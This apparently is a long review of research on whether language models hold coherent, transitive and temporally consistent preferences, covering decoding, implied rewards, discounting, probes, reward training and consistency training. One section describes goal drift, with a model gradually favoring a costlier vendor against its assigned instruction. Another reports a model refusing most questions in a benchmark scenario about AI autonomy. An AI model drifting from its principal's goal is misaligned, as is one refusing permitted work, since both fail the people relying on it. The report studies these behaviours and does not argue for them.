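A model's probabilities also have no predictable trend as it writes. Suppose half of its reasoning traces lead to a 90% probability of choosing A and the other half lead to 30%. Before the model starts to reason, the probability of choosing A is the average of the two, 60%, so the expected change is zero.

*Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about prediction errors. If a token has a probability of 0.7, its error is 0.3 when the program draws it and −0.7 when it doesn't, so the error averages to zero. The running total of these errors is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Zhu and colleagues also derived a formula for how widely the total should vary, and their measurements on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion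 parameters closely matched it. A network with random weights would match the formula too, because the program draws each token from the same probabilities that define the error.

### A plan is only text

A model can obey the chain rule and still break its plans. Suppose the model that manages a yearly budget plans in January, with a probability of 90%, to keep a fifth of the money for repairs, and that after writing this plan it spends the money on furniture in November with a probability of 99%. The model then makes the plan and breaks it 89% of the time. Its probabilities still obey the chain rule, since the 99% is the same whether we calculate it in January or read it off in November. Some weights produce exactly these probabilities, by the theorem of Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis.

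Similarly, a person may correctly predict that she will break her diet, but she still breaks it.

The model's stated forecasts of its own choices may also be wrong, because the forecast and the choice come from different contexts. For example, if a user asks in January what the model will do in November, it may answer "repairs" with near certainty and then buy furniture when November comes.

A plan the model doesn't write down is even less stable. Suppose a user asks a model to pick one of three cities silently, answer ten questions about it, and then reveal it. The network's activations depend only on the text, and the only randomness is in sampling each token. So either the text already determines the city, or the choice stays open until the model names one. If the choice is open, rerunning the reveal can give a different city after the same ten answers.

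### Greedy decoding can miss the best answer

Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, which may not begin the most probable answer. Suppose a model recommends a city for a conference, with these probabilities:

| Answer | First token | Second token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | "New", 0.6 | "York", 0.5 | 0.3 |
| New Orleans | "New", 0.6 | "Orleans", 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Boston | "Boston", 0.4 | none | 0.4 |

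Boston is the most probable answer, but greedy decoding starts with "New" and produces an answer with a probability of only 0.3. If the prompt labelled the cities A, B and C, and each label had the same probability as its city's full name, greedy decoding would choose Boston. The result therefore depends on whether two options share a first token.

The model's choice also depends on options it does not pick. If we remove New Orleans and keep the odds between Boston and New York the same, Boston has a probability of 57% and wins. Adding New Orleans can thus change the choice from Boston to New York.

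Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this problem, since each city comes up as often as its probability implies. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces Boston's share from 40% to 31%, because it favors the more probable first token, which isn't Boston's. Applying the same temperature to the probabilities of whole answers would instead raise Boston's share to 47%.

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues describe the underlying limitation as having to commit to a single token at every step without exploring several continuations, and they propose a training method intended to address it. Another remedy is beam search, which keeps several unfinished texts and compares their total probabilities. With two texts, it would keep both "New" and "Boston" after the first step and find the better answer.

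### Every model is optimal for some reward

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a reward is a number that measures how good an action is. A policy is "soft-optimal" if it maximizes the expected total reward plus the entropy of its choices, which measures their randomness. Blondel and colleagues show that every language model is a soft-optimal policy for some reward, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

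The reward can be calculated from the logits. Let q(s, y) be the logit of token y after text s, and let s′ be the text with y added. At a temperature of 1, the reward for y is

$$r(s,y)=q(s,y)-V(s'),\qquad V(s')=\ln\sum_j e^{q(s',j)}$$

For the token that ends the text, the reward is just its logit. V measures how valuable it is to have reached a certain text, given everything that could follow. When we add up the rewards along a complete text, each V cancels against the one that turns the next logit into a log-probability. What remains is

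$$R(\text{text})=\ln P(\text{text}\mid \text{prompt})+\text{constant}$$

So a text's total reward is its log-probability, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The model is optimal because the reward is high for exactly the texts the model tends to write.

If we set the constant to zero in the conference example, the rewards are −1.20 for New York and New Orleans and −0.92 for Boston. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives an average reward of −1.09 and an entropy of 1.09, for a total of 0. Always choosing Boston totals −0.92 and greedy decoding totals −1.20, since neither has any entropy. The token "New" gets the higher logit because it leads to two answers, and the entropy term rewards keeping both possible. A sampled model is therefore soft-optimal for its implied reward, but the same model under greedy decoding usually isn't.

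Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *From r to Q*, while studying direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on human preferences without a separate reward model. They note that the implied reward may not be "smooth or well-behaved". It also isn't unique, because adding a constant to all logits at one point in a text leaves the probabilities unchanged but moves reward between neighboring tokens.

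Because the result covers every model, it is weak evidence that any particular model is an agent with goals. It applies to a network with random weights and to the model that breaks its budget plan, whose implied reward is highest for planning repairs and then buying furniture. Even the earlier three-prompt cycle fits, because the reward can differ between prompts. The result would be more informative if a simple reward recovered from some prompts predicted the model's choices in others.

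Blondel and colleagues instead set out to show that next-token prediction does not rule out planning ahead. Critics such as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that the training objective is short-sighted. Blondel and colleagues reply that if a model fits the data perfectly, its logits include V, and thus the value of everything that could follow. They attribute failures to plan to the difficulty of reaching this perfect fit.

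The network has to estimate the value of all possible continuations from the text so far, which can be very hard because the exact calculation takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Their experiments used tiny models, for which they could do the exact calculation. They also prove that if a model's logits are off by at most ε, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution over texts of up to T tokens and the ideal distribution is at most 2Tε. With errors of 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, this limit is 20, too loose to guarantee much about a long plan.

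### Do predictions change without new information?

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes tested a stronger kind of consistency than the chain rule provides. They consider a company that compares a headache drug with ibuprofen in a trial of 100 patients, half on each. After 50 results, the company has a language model generate the other 50 many times, and uses the average to decide whether to continue the trial.

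The order of the patients carries no information, so the model should predict the same for patient 51 as for patient 100, if they have the same treatment and characteristics. If Z₁ to Zₙ are the observed results, the condition for any later result is

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$$

Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property. They calculate the right-hand side by letting the model generate the results in between and averaging over many runs.

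Suppose a model gives one patient a 50% chance of recovery. If it generates a recovery for that patient, it gives the next patient a 90% chance, and if it generates a failure, 30%. The next patient's chance is then 60% on average, although nobody has observed anything new. These numbers obey the chain rule, which relates predictions about the same patient at different times but doesn't require different patients to have the same chance. By contrast, a Bayesian who starts by treating every recovery rate as equally likely goes from 50% to 67% after a recovery and to 33% after a failure, which averages to 50%.

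A trader could exploit the difference. He pays the model 50 dollars for a bet that returns 100 if a new patient recovers. He then has the model generate a result for another patient and sells the bet back at the model's new price, which is 90 dollars after a recovery and 30 after a failure. He gains 10 dollars on average, though he loses 20 whenever the model generates a failure.

In the simplest experiment, Falck and colleagues showed models 50 zeros and ones, drawn with a fixed probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for a one, and had them continue the sequence for 25 or 100 more draws. With 25 draws, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 often did not. Violations were more frequent with 100 draws. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they compared except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated in a test that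 described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in ordinary language.

Falck and colleagues did not expect perfect results, because nothing in the transformer design enforces the property. They note that small failures accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the right procedure at each draw does so at least once in 22% of runs with 25 draws and 63% of runs with 100. The researchers therefore removed outliers and focused on short runs.

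*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) applies these findings to studies that use models in place of people. It notes that transformers can learn to imitate an ideal Bayesian predictor in some controlled settings, but that this depends on their training, so in this report's terms the martingale property is emergent at best.

#### Small errors and long runs

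Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such tests rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that we should ask how much the errors cost. They measured the cost as the extra log loss compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor, in bits. After 256 examples, the costs per prediction were:

| Model | Two possible symbols | Four possible symbols |
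|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.011 | 0.022 |

For comparison, a forecaster who gives heads a 58% chance on a fair coin also loses about 0.02 bits per toss. Before scoring, Chlon and colleagues mixed each model's prediction with 1% of a uniform distribution, which prevents very large losses from a single overconfident prediction.

They also prove that a low cost limits how much the order of the examples can matter. At 0.020 bits, predictions for two random orders of the same examples can differ by at most about 17 percentage points (root mean square). The actual differences may be much smaller, but a low cost alone does not show that order is unimportant for a close decision.

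The two findings are compatible, partly because they concern different situations. Chlon and colleagues scored the next prediction after a given set of examples, while Falck and colleagues let models continue from their own output. In a long continuation, each small error becomes part of the context for later predictions and can make further errors more likely. A model may therefore give a good forecast for one patient but a misleading one when it generates fifty patients in a row. Both experiments used older models, so their numbers may not apply to current ones.

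### Sticking to earlier choices

A model can avoid a cycle within one conversation if it takes its earlier choices into account. Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model, whose preferences would have to hold across all conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists only within one. The agent of the context has access to its earlier answers. If it has already given A a probability of 30% and B a probability of 40%, and A and B are mutually exclusive, a powerful model can use those answers to assign "A or B" a probability of 70%. The idea builds on work by Shanahan and colleagues (2023), who describe a chatbot as playing different characters in different conversations.

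Goldstein compares this to resolute choice, a theory on which an agent sticks to whatever follows from its earlier choices, even if its current preferences favor something else. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it is resolute and has already chosen A over B and B over C, it will also choose A over C.

The agent's final ranking depends on the order of the questions. If someone first asks about B and C and then about C and A, the agent picks B over C and C over A, which commits it to B over A. A third order leads to the ranking CAB. The same model can therefore end up with three different rankings in three conversations, even though its choices within each conversation are transitive.

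Even within a single conversation, resoluteness limits the losses from a money pump but doesn't prevent them. Suppose the agent holds A and pays a fee of 1 to swap it for C, then another 1 to swap C for B. These trades commit it to B over A, so it refuses to swap back, and the trader can't begin another round. But it has already paid 2 to end up with B, although it would have chosen A over B if asked directly at the start.

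Goldstein leaves open whether, in such cases, the first choices give the context agent coherent desires or override underlying desires that stay incoherent. For a user, it matters more whether the first choice was good, because a perfectly resolute model sticks to it for the rest of the conversation, even if it was a bad choice sampled by chance.

A model can also be too resolute, since temporal consistency allows an agent to change its plans when it learns something relevant. A model that planned to spend the budget on furniture should reconsider if the roof collapses. An experiment that counts every departure from a plan as a failure would give the best scores to models that keep to their plans even when new information is a good reason to change them.

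### Drift over a long task

Goal drift is a model's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long task, without new instructions or relevant new information. Suppose a company tells a model to buy office supplies from the cheapest vendor. After many orders, the model begins to favor a more expensive vendor, perhaps because the recent text is full of that vendor's messages. The original instruction is still in the context, but nothing in the architecture keeps its influence constant as the text grows.

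A model's own mistakes can add to the drift. Suppose it has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong vendor in each of 100 orders. If earlier mistakes don't affect later orders, it makes one mistake on average. Now suppose the chance rises to 20% once the context contains a mistake, because the model imitates its earlier orders. It then makes about eight mistakes on average. In both cases, 37% of runs contain no mistakes, so the share of perfect runs would not reveal the difference.

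To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter can change one correct order in a transcript to a mistake and compare how the model continues from each version. If the later orders differ, the model's earlier output is part of the cause. The experimenter can also repeat the original instruction late in the task. If the drift disappears, the model could still follow the goal but was giving it too little weight.

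### When the context is replaced

A model can follow a plan only if the plan is in its context or the model would make the same plan again. When a conversation ends, or grows so long that the program drops the oldest text, the plan may be lost. Goldstein writes that once another context replaces the first, the initial agent is gone.

Programs often replace older text with a summary, which can omit some or all of a plan. Suppose the plan was to reserve a fifth of the budget for repairs unless the landlord agreed to pay for them. If the summary includes only the reserve, the model may keep holding that money even after the landlord agrees. If the summary omits the plan, the model may spend the money immediately.

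This loss is structural because the network computes exactly the same logits after two histories if they lead to the same summary and the rest of the context is also the same. Suppose the summary records only that the model "set a budget", and the January plan was to buy repairs in 70% of the histories that lead to this summary and furniture in the other 30%. Even the best possible model can then follow the original plan in at most 70% of cases.

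Some agents don't need to remember their plans, because they would make the same plan again. If a model always prefers the cheapest vendor, it will choose that vendor in a fresh conversation with no record of its earlier choices. When a plan involves payments at different dates, whether the model would make the same plan again depends on how it discounts the future.

### Discounting

Discounting means giving less weight to a payment the later it comes. The two standard formulas for the present value of an amount A after a delay of t days are

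$$V_{\text{exp}}=A\,\delta^{t},\qquad V_{\text{hyp}}=\frac{A}{1+kt}$$

Exponential discounting multiplies the value by the same factor δ for each day of delay. Hyperbolic discounting reduces it steeply at first and more slowly later, and k sets how steeply.

Suppose an agent can have 100 dollars now or 120 tomorrow, and faces the same choice with both payments delayed by 30 days. With k = 0.25 per day for the hyperbolic formula and δ = 0.8 for the exponential one, the values are:

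| | 100 now | 120 in 1 day | 100 in 30 days | 120 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 96 | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Exponential | 100 | 96 | 0.124 | 0.119 |

The exponential agent prefers the 100 in both cases, because adding 30 days to both delays multiplies both values by the same number. The hyperbolic agent takes the 100 if it is available now but prefers the 120 if both payments come 30 days later.

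If the hyperbolic agent applies the same formula again as the dates approach, it will abandon its plan. It prefers the 120 dollars until one day before the earlier payment, when it becomes indifferent, and on the day of that payment it takes the 100. Suppose the agent starts with a claim to 100 dollars in 30 days. A trader can charge it a small fee to exchange that claim for 120 dollars in 31 days, then charge another fee on day 30 to exchange it back. The agent ends up with its original claim, minus the two fees.

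Asking a person both questions on the same day tests only stationarity, and some of Halevy's students failed that test but still kept to their plans. If someone asks a language model the same question in a fresh conversation, with no date or other new text, its probabilities are the same in March as in April (apart from numerical errors), so its choices are time invariant, whatever its weights. By Halevy's result, a time-invariant model that violates stationarity must also be time inconsistent.

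For a model that makes each decision in a fresh conversation, a test of stationarity is therefore also a test of temporal consistency. This no longer holds if the prompt includes the date, the earlier plan or the model's previous answer. A model that reads "you decided to wait for the 120" might wait, even if it would take the 100 without that reminder.

Evidence on how models discount future rewards is limited. The blog post *AI is only human* summarizes experiments by Bini and colleagues (2026), who gave models classic tests of human biases. The six tests of preferences included hyperbolic discounting, loss aversion and narrow framing. GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed clear human-like biases in many of the tasks, while Llama more often gave the rational answer on preferences. On questions about statistics and probability, most models except Llama nearly always answered rationally.

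The post combines the results of the six preference tests, so a model's human-like score may come mostly from loss aversion or another bias rather than from discounting. The tests are also well known, and the training text probably includes them along with the typical human answers and the textbook explanation of why those answers are irrational. A model might repeat the answers or the explanation without discounting the same way in real decisions. Less familiar choices, such as when to replace a machine or pay a supplier, would be a better test, especially if only some runs included the model's earlier plan in the context.

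## Where does the coherence that models show come from?

The transformer architecture does not link a model's answers to separate prompts, so any agreement between them must come from something else. Possible sources are how the trained weights represent the options, the text or rewards used in training, calculations the model writes out before it answers, and methods developers add to make its answers consistent.

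### A line learned from neighboring pairs

The clearest example of learned transitivity comes from very small transformers. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) gave 10, 15 or 20 meaningless tokens a hidden order and trained networks to tell which of two tokens comes first. The networks trained only on pairs of neighbors in the order, shown in both directions. With 15 tokens, Singh trained a network on 14 pairs and tested it on the other 91.

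The networks had one layer and about 50,000 parameters. They learned the training pairs almost immediately and the distant pairs only later. As they began to get the distant pairs right, their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the items) moved toward a single line. With 15 items, positions along this line correlated at 0.96 with the hidden order.

Singh explains the line with weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Suppose the network compares items by their scores, where the score sᵢ is the position of the embedding hᵢ along a fixed direction. If training requires each item to lead its neighbor by at least γ, weight decay favors the solution to

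$$\min \sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1}-s_i\ge\gamma$$

Any part of an embedding perpendicular to the fixed direction adds to the sum without changing a score, so the best solution puts all the items on one line. Gaps larger than γ also add to the sum, so the items are evenly spaced.

This proof assumes that the network gives each item one score, which already rules out cycles. A transformer that reads both items could compare them in other ways, so the evidence that training leads to a consistent order comes from the experiment, not the proof.

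The networks were also more confident about distant pairs than about close ones, even when they got every pair right. People and animals show the same pattern, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. Step-by-step inference predicts the opposite. If each step is right 95% of the time, a chain of five steps is right only 77% of the time. If the network places the items on a line and compares their positions, and neighbors differ by 1 in log-odds, it is right 73% of the time for neighbors and 99% for items five places apart. This is the Bradley–Terry pattern, which satisfies strong transitivity.

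In the trained networks, the gaps were wider near the ends of the line. Singh attributes this to the end items appearing in only one training pair, but the proof already accounts for that and still predicts equal gaps. A better explanation is that the actual training loss keeps falling as gaps widen, and widening a middle gap incurs a larger penalty because it pushes more items away from the center. With four items, the standard loss plus a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of squared scores gives outer gaps of 1.41 and a middle gap of 1.10.

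The order depends on the details of training. It never appeared without weight decay, and with constant weight decay both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs peaked and then deteriorated. Singh reports each network at the point in training where it did best on the distant pairs, so the results show what such networks can reach, and stopping at another time might give worse results. Singh also did not alter the line to see whether the answers changed.

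Singh found weaker traces of the same geometry in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a language model trained on ordinary text. The best correlation with the true order was about 0.81 for digits but only 0.41 for months, which repeat in a cycle and so don't fit on a line. The directions for digits, months and words for size were almost perpendicular to one another. Having an order within each domain does not give a model a common scale for comparing things from different domains, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact.

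### Orders given in the prompt

Singh's networks stored the order in their weights. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared this with an order given in the context. When the order of seven items stayed the same throughout training, a small transformer generalized to distant pairs. When each example had a new order and listed its neighboring pairs in the context, the network learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. It failed on distant pairs unless they included the first or last item in the order.

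The network could learn to infer distant pairs from the context if its training included such pairs. Earlier training on linear regression problems also helped, probably because it encouraged the network to represent each item as a number. Geerts and colleagues report a similar difference in large language models, which were more transitive when the relations matched what they had learned in training. A model may therefore rank familiar options consistently but make mistakes with preferences that a user has just described, at least if it answers without reasoning in writing first.

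Learning from neighboring pairs is also harder in some larger models. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Relational Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added new tokens to Llama 3 and Mistral models and trained only their embeddings. When the training data stated only that each item is smaller than the next, the models did not reliably infer the order of more distant pairs. Llama 3 8B did infer it when the data also stated that the larger item in each neighboring pair is not smaller than the other and that no item is smaller than itself. Singh's networks likewise saw every pair in both directions, so they could not succeed by always giving the same answer.

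### Internal directions for preferences

Some larger models seem to have a common scale for very different options. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, which included math problems and requests for fiction. They fitted a utility to each task using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They also trained a probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict each task's utility from the activations produced when the model read that task alone.

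On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of the probe's training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. In Gemma, the researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Reversing the sign changed how often the model chose the first task from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect.

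If Gemma's choices depended only on one such value per task, they would be transitive, like the rankings of a reward model that scores each answer separately. The experiment cannot show that they depend only on this value, because the probe was trained on fitted utilities, which never contain a cycle even when the choices do. The probe also leaves about a quarter of the variance in Gemma's utilities unexplained.

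A probe can be accurate without finding the activations that determine a choice. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best directions for reading truthfulness and sentiment from a model differed from the best ones for changing its behavior. This is less of a concern for Gemma, because changing its activations along the probe's direction changed its choices.

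The values also depend on the rest of the prompt. By default, the probe rated harmless tasks above harmful ones in Gemma, but a prompt that told the model to play an evil character reversed the order. A model can therefore use the same internal direction in two conversations and still rank the options differently.

### What training text passes on

Almost everyone prefers more money to less, so a model can learn this preference by predicting text. When writers disagree, a model that predicts them perfectly and decodes greedily still chooses transitively if more than half of them share one ranking. Otherwise, its choices can form a Condorcet cycle, in which it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

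An early experiment tested whether training on text by consistent authors is enough to make a model coherent. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) simulated 15 authors who each held a consistent ranking of some of 200 items and wrote short texts in an artificial language about which item ranks below which. Betz and Richardson trained a separate T5 model on each of 60 collections of 100,000 texts. The collections differed in how much the simulated authors agreed. T5, an older type of transformer, can fill in missing words, so they treated the probability it gave the missing word as its degree of belief.

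For transitivity, Betz and Richardson required a model's degree of belief that A ranks below C to be at least the product of its degrees of belief that A ranks below B and that B ranks below C. Depending on the model, the beliefs could violate this condition in more than 15% of cases, although no author in the training data had contradicted himself. Betz and Richardson suggest that the models in effect pool these authors' opinions one statement at a time.

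Their condition is stricter than the laws of probability. If writers are split equally among the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a perfect predictor assigns probability 2/3 to "A comes before B", 2/3 to "B comes before C", and 1/3 to the conclusion "A comes before C", which is less than the required 4/9. Some of the violations may therefore accurately reflect disagreement among writers.

Betz and Richardson next had the models train on their own output. In each of 300 rounds, a model started from statements it strongly believed, wrote new texts, and trained on statements from the more probable ones, mixed with some of the original text. Violations of transitivity became less frequent. They then taught the models a statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. When self-training continued, the beliefs stayed about as consistent as before. When a model trained only on the new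 statement and its own earlier beliefs, the measures of transitivity violations more than quadrupled.

Self-training made beliefs more consistent without adding information about the world, so greater consistency did not indicate greater accuracy. The artificial language had only two relations, and these results may not hold for models trained on natural language.

### What reward training changes

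Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, π(y) the trained model's probability, r(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Training aims to maximize

$$J=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

To find the best probabilities, we define

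$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Solving the first equation for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

$$J=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The last sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy, and its logarithm is

$$\ln\pi^*(y)=\ln\pi_0(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\ln Z$$

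The trained log-probability is therefore the base log-probability plus the reward divided by β, up to a constant. The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. If the base model produces A rather than B at odds of 60 to 40, B's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5, the trained model produces B rather than A 83% of the time.

The formula applies to each prompt separately. A reward ranks the answers to "A or B?", but the formula doesn't relate them to the answers to "B or C?". Even a reward that is consistent across prompts doesn't remove an inconsistency in the base model.

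Take the earlier three-prompt cycle, in which A leads B, B leads C, and C leads A by 1 each. Suppose the reward is 2 for choosing A, 1 for B and 0 for C, whatever the other option is:

| Penalty weight β | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73% | 73% | 27% | fails | fails |
| 4 | 78% | 78% | 38% | fails | fails |
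| 1 | 88% | 88% | 73% | holds | fails |
| 0.5 | 95% | 95% | 95% | holds | holds |

If you add A's lead over B to B's lead over C and subtract A's lead over C, you still get 3 in every row, because the rewards cancel out. A lower β removes the cycle only by making the consistent part of the preferences larger than the cyclic part. When β is 1, there is no cycle, but strong transitivity fails, as it did in many of the tests by Chawla and colleagues. Their results may have other causes, but reward training could produce this pattern.

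Training can also strengthen a cycle. If the reward favors, by 1 in each case, A over B, B over C, and C over A, the model with β at 0.5 follows the cycle in 95% of draws for each pair. In practice, developers mostly reward answers to users' requests and don't cover every pair of options, so the effect on pairs left out of training depends on how the trained model generalizes.

### Calculating expected value

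A model can also make consistent choices by applying the same formula each time. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 units of a game currency and an even chance of 20 units or nothing. They used the choices to estimate the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which a model is indifferent between the two options. The estimate is about 9.5 for a model that maximizes expected value but takes the sure amount when it equals the gamble's expected value of 10.

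Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models also tended to give more similar answers when the researchers repeated the question or changed the option order or answer format. Four recent models, tested with more variations, differed as follows:

| Model | Repeats | Option order | Wording | All amounts in one prompt or separately |
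|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 1.459 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent. The other columns give the largest difference between versions, excluding the most variable fifth of the wordings. These numbers measure variation, so Opus 5 was the least stable model, although the paper's text describes it as more stable than the rest.

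Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are more stable because they increasingly choose by calculating expected value, which gives the same result regardless of the question's wording. Consistent with this, older models came closer to maximizing expected value when all the amounts appeared together or when the models explained their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

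But older and newer models differed mainly in how much a scenario's story influenced their choices, rather than in their ability to calculate. The researchers examined 13,538 answers in which older and newer models departed from expected value in more realistic scenarios. Except for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and GPT-5.6, every model stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers. Older models mostly did the calculation and then went against it because of the story. Among answers that followed expected value, the share in which the model ignored the story altogether rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

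A fixed limit can evidently make choices as stable as a formula such as expected value can. In stories where a bad outcome had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models avoided the risk, and changes to the prompt moved their certainty equivalents by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a normalized scale. The shifts were 0.15 to 0.24 when the bad outcome was just a lower number, such as less revenue.

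A model that always maximized expected value would avoid both cycles and dominated options, but these models did not always maximize it. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble was worth 10 dollars on average, but at 10 million dollars it would accept a discount of about 8% from the expected value to avoid the risk. Claude Sonnet 5's discount grew from 10% to 24%. A person may also become more cautious as the stakes rise, so this isn't incoherent in itself, but it means that a test with small amounts does not predict choices about large ones.

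Newer models are not always more stable, either. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

#### Does a computed rule count as a preference?

A model that chooses by calculating expected values has preferences under Chawla and colleagues' definition, because it behaves as if an ordering of the options produced its choices. Similarly, an investor who uses a calculator to compare expected returns still has a preference for money. However, the model's ranking may apply only to the numbers in the prompt. A model that reliably prefers an expected 10 units to 9 may have no stable ranking of two jobs or two apartments.

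A formula can settle a choice between an earlier and a later reward only if someone supplies a discount rate. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on such choices, listing the short-term option first and then second. For time horizons of one to five years, models from several families gave the same answer in both orders less than half of the time. An experimenter could test whether a model's ranking depends on calculation by describing the same options with and without numbers and comparing the choices.

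### Training for consistency

Developers can also train for consistency directly. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a model that answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. It describes a 2020 remedy by Asai and Hajishirzi, who used logical rules to derive additional training examples and penalized answers that contradict each other. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) addresses the same problem for preferences and includes transitivity among its requirements.

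The measured gains are real but uneven. In Shaki and colleagues' experiment, additional examples of this kind raised Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on tests of several logical relations from 45% to 65%. Part of this increase came from a change in the test questions, since a baseline that ignored their content also rose, from 39% to 49%. Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning raised transitivity for one target attitude to risk but lowered it for the other.

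A penalty on cycles also doesn't determine which preference in the cycle should change, so training can reverse a correct one. Covering every triple is difficult too, because 50 options form 19,600 triples, not counting reworded questions.

### Leaving the choice to a program

A conventional program can guarantee transitivity by storing one utility for each option and always choosing the option with the highest. The language model then only has to supply the utilities once and recognize the options later. Betz and Richardson mention several systems that pair a language model with a separate module to enforce consistency. They argue that such systems provide no evidence about whether rationality emerges from learning language, because their designers built the rationality in.

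This guarantee covers only the entries in the table. If order effects or an unlucky sample distorted the original utilities, the program will make the same mistake every time. It can also choose dominated options unless the stored utilities satisfy dominance.

The model can also reintroduce inconsistency when it matches an offer to an entry. Suppose it matches a hotel room to an entry worth 60 dollars when a trader calls it "garden view" and to one worth 40 when he calls it "ground floor". The trader can sell the program the room under the first description for 60 dollars and buy it back under the second for 40. The program's owner loses 20 dollars each time, even though the program's choices between entries are transitive.

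A stored table of utilities also helps with temporal consistency, because it remains available when the model's context is replaced. But the program needs a rule for updating the table. If the program gets new utilities from the model each month, a change in the wording of the prompt can alter them even though nothing relevant has happened.

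## Can a language model be treated as a rational agent?

Calling a language model a rational agent can mean that its past choices fit a utility function, that the same function predicts its choices in new situations, or that beliefs and desires produce its choices. These claims need different evidence. A thermostat's behavior fits a utility function that peaks at 20 degrees, and the function predicts when the heating will come on, but few people would conclude that the thermostat has desires.

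### Summarizing choices

A utility function often summarizes a model's choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of religions, animals, countries or policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on pairs left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. But the left-out pairs came from the same questionnaire, so this is only weak evidence about behavior outside it.

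A simple summary of a model's choices can also attribute the wrong preferences to it. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) describes an agent that has one strict ranking and always picks the best option from the menu as it interprets it. For example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization, but the agent interprets "economics" too broadly and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

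In one of their examples, the agent ranks A above B and B above C, but it takes A for B, B for C, and C for A:

| Menu | What the agent reads | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | B or C | B |
| A or C | B or A | A |
| B or C | C or A | A |

An observer would infer from the first two rows that the agent ranks B first, A second and C third. In the third row, the agent recommends something that is not on the menu, even though its preferences are transitive throughout.

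Kops and Tsakas assume that the agent's reading is monotonic, which means that it still sees everything it saw in a menu when the menu gets longer. They prove that a strict ranking and a monotonic reading can explain a set of choices if and only if the choices satisfy one condition, which rules out certain cycles. Often several rankings explain the same choices, so an agent can recommend what its user wants in every observed case even though its ranking differs from hers.

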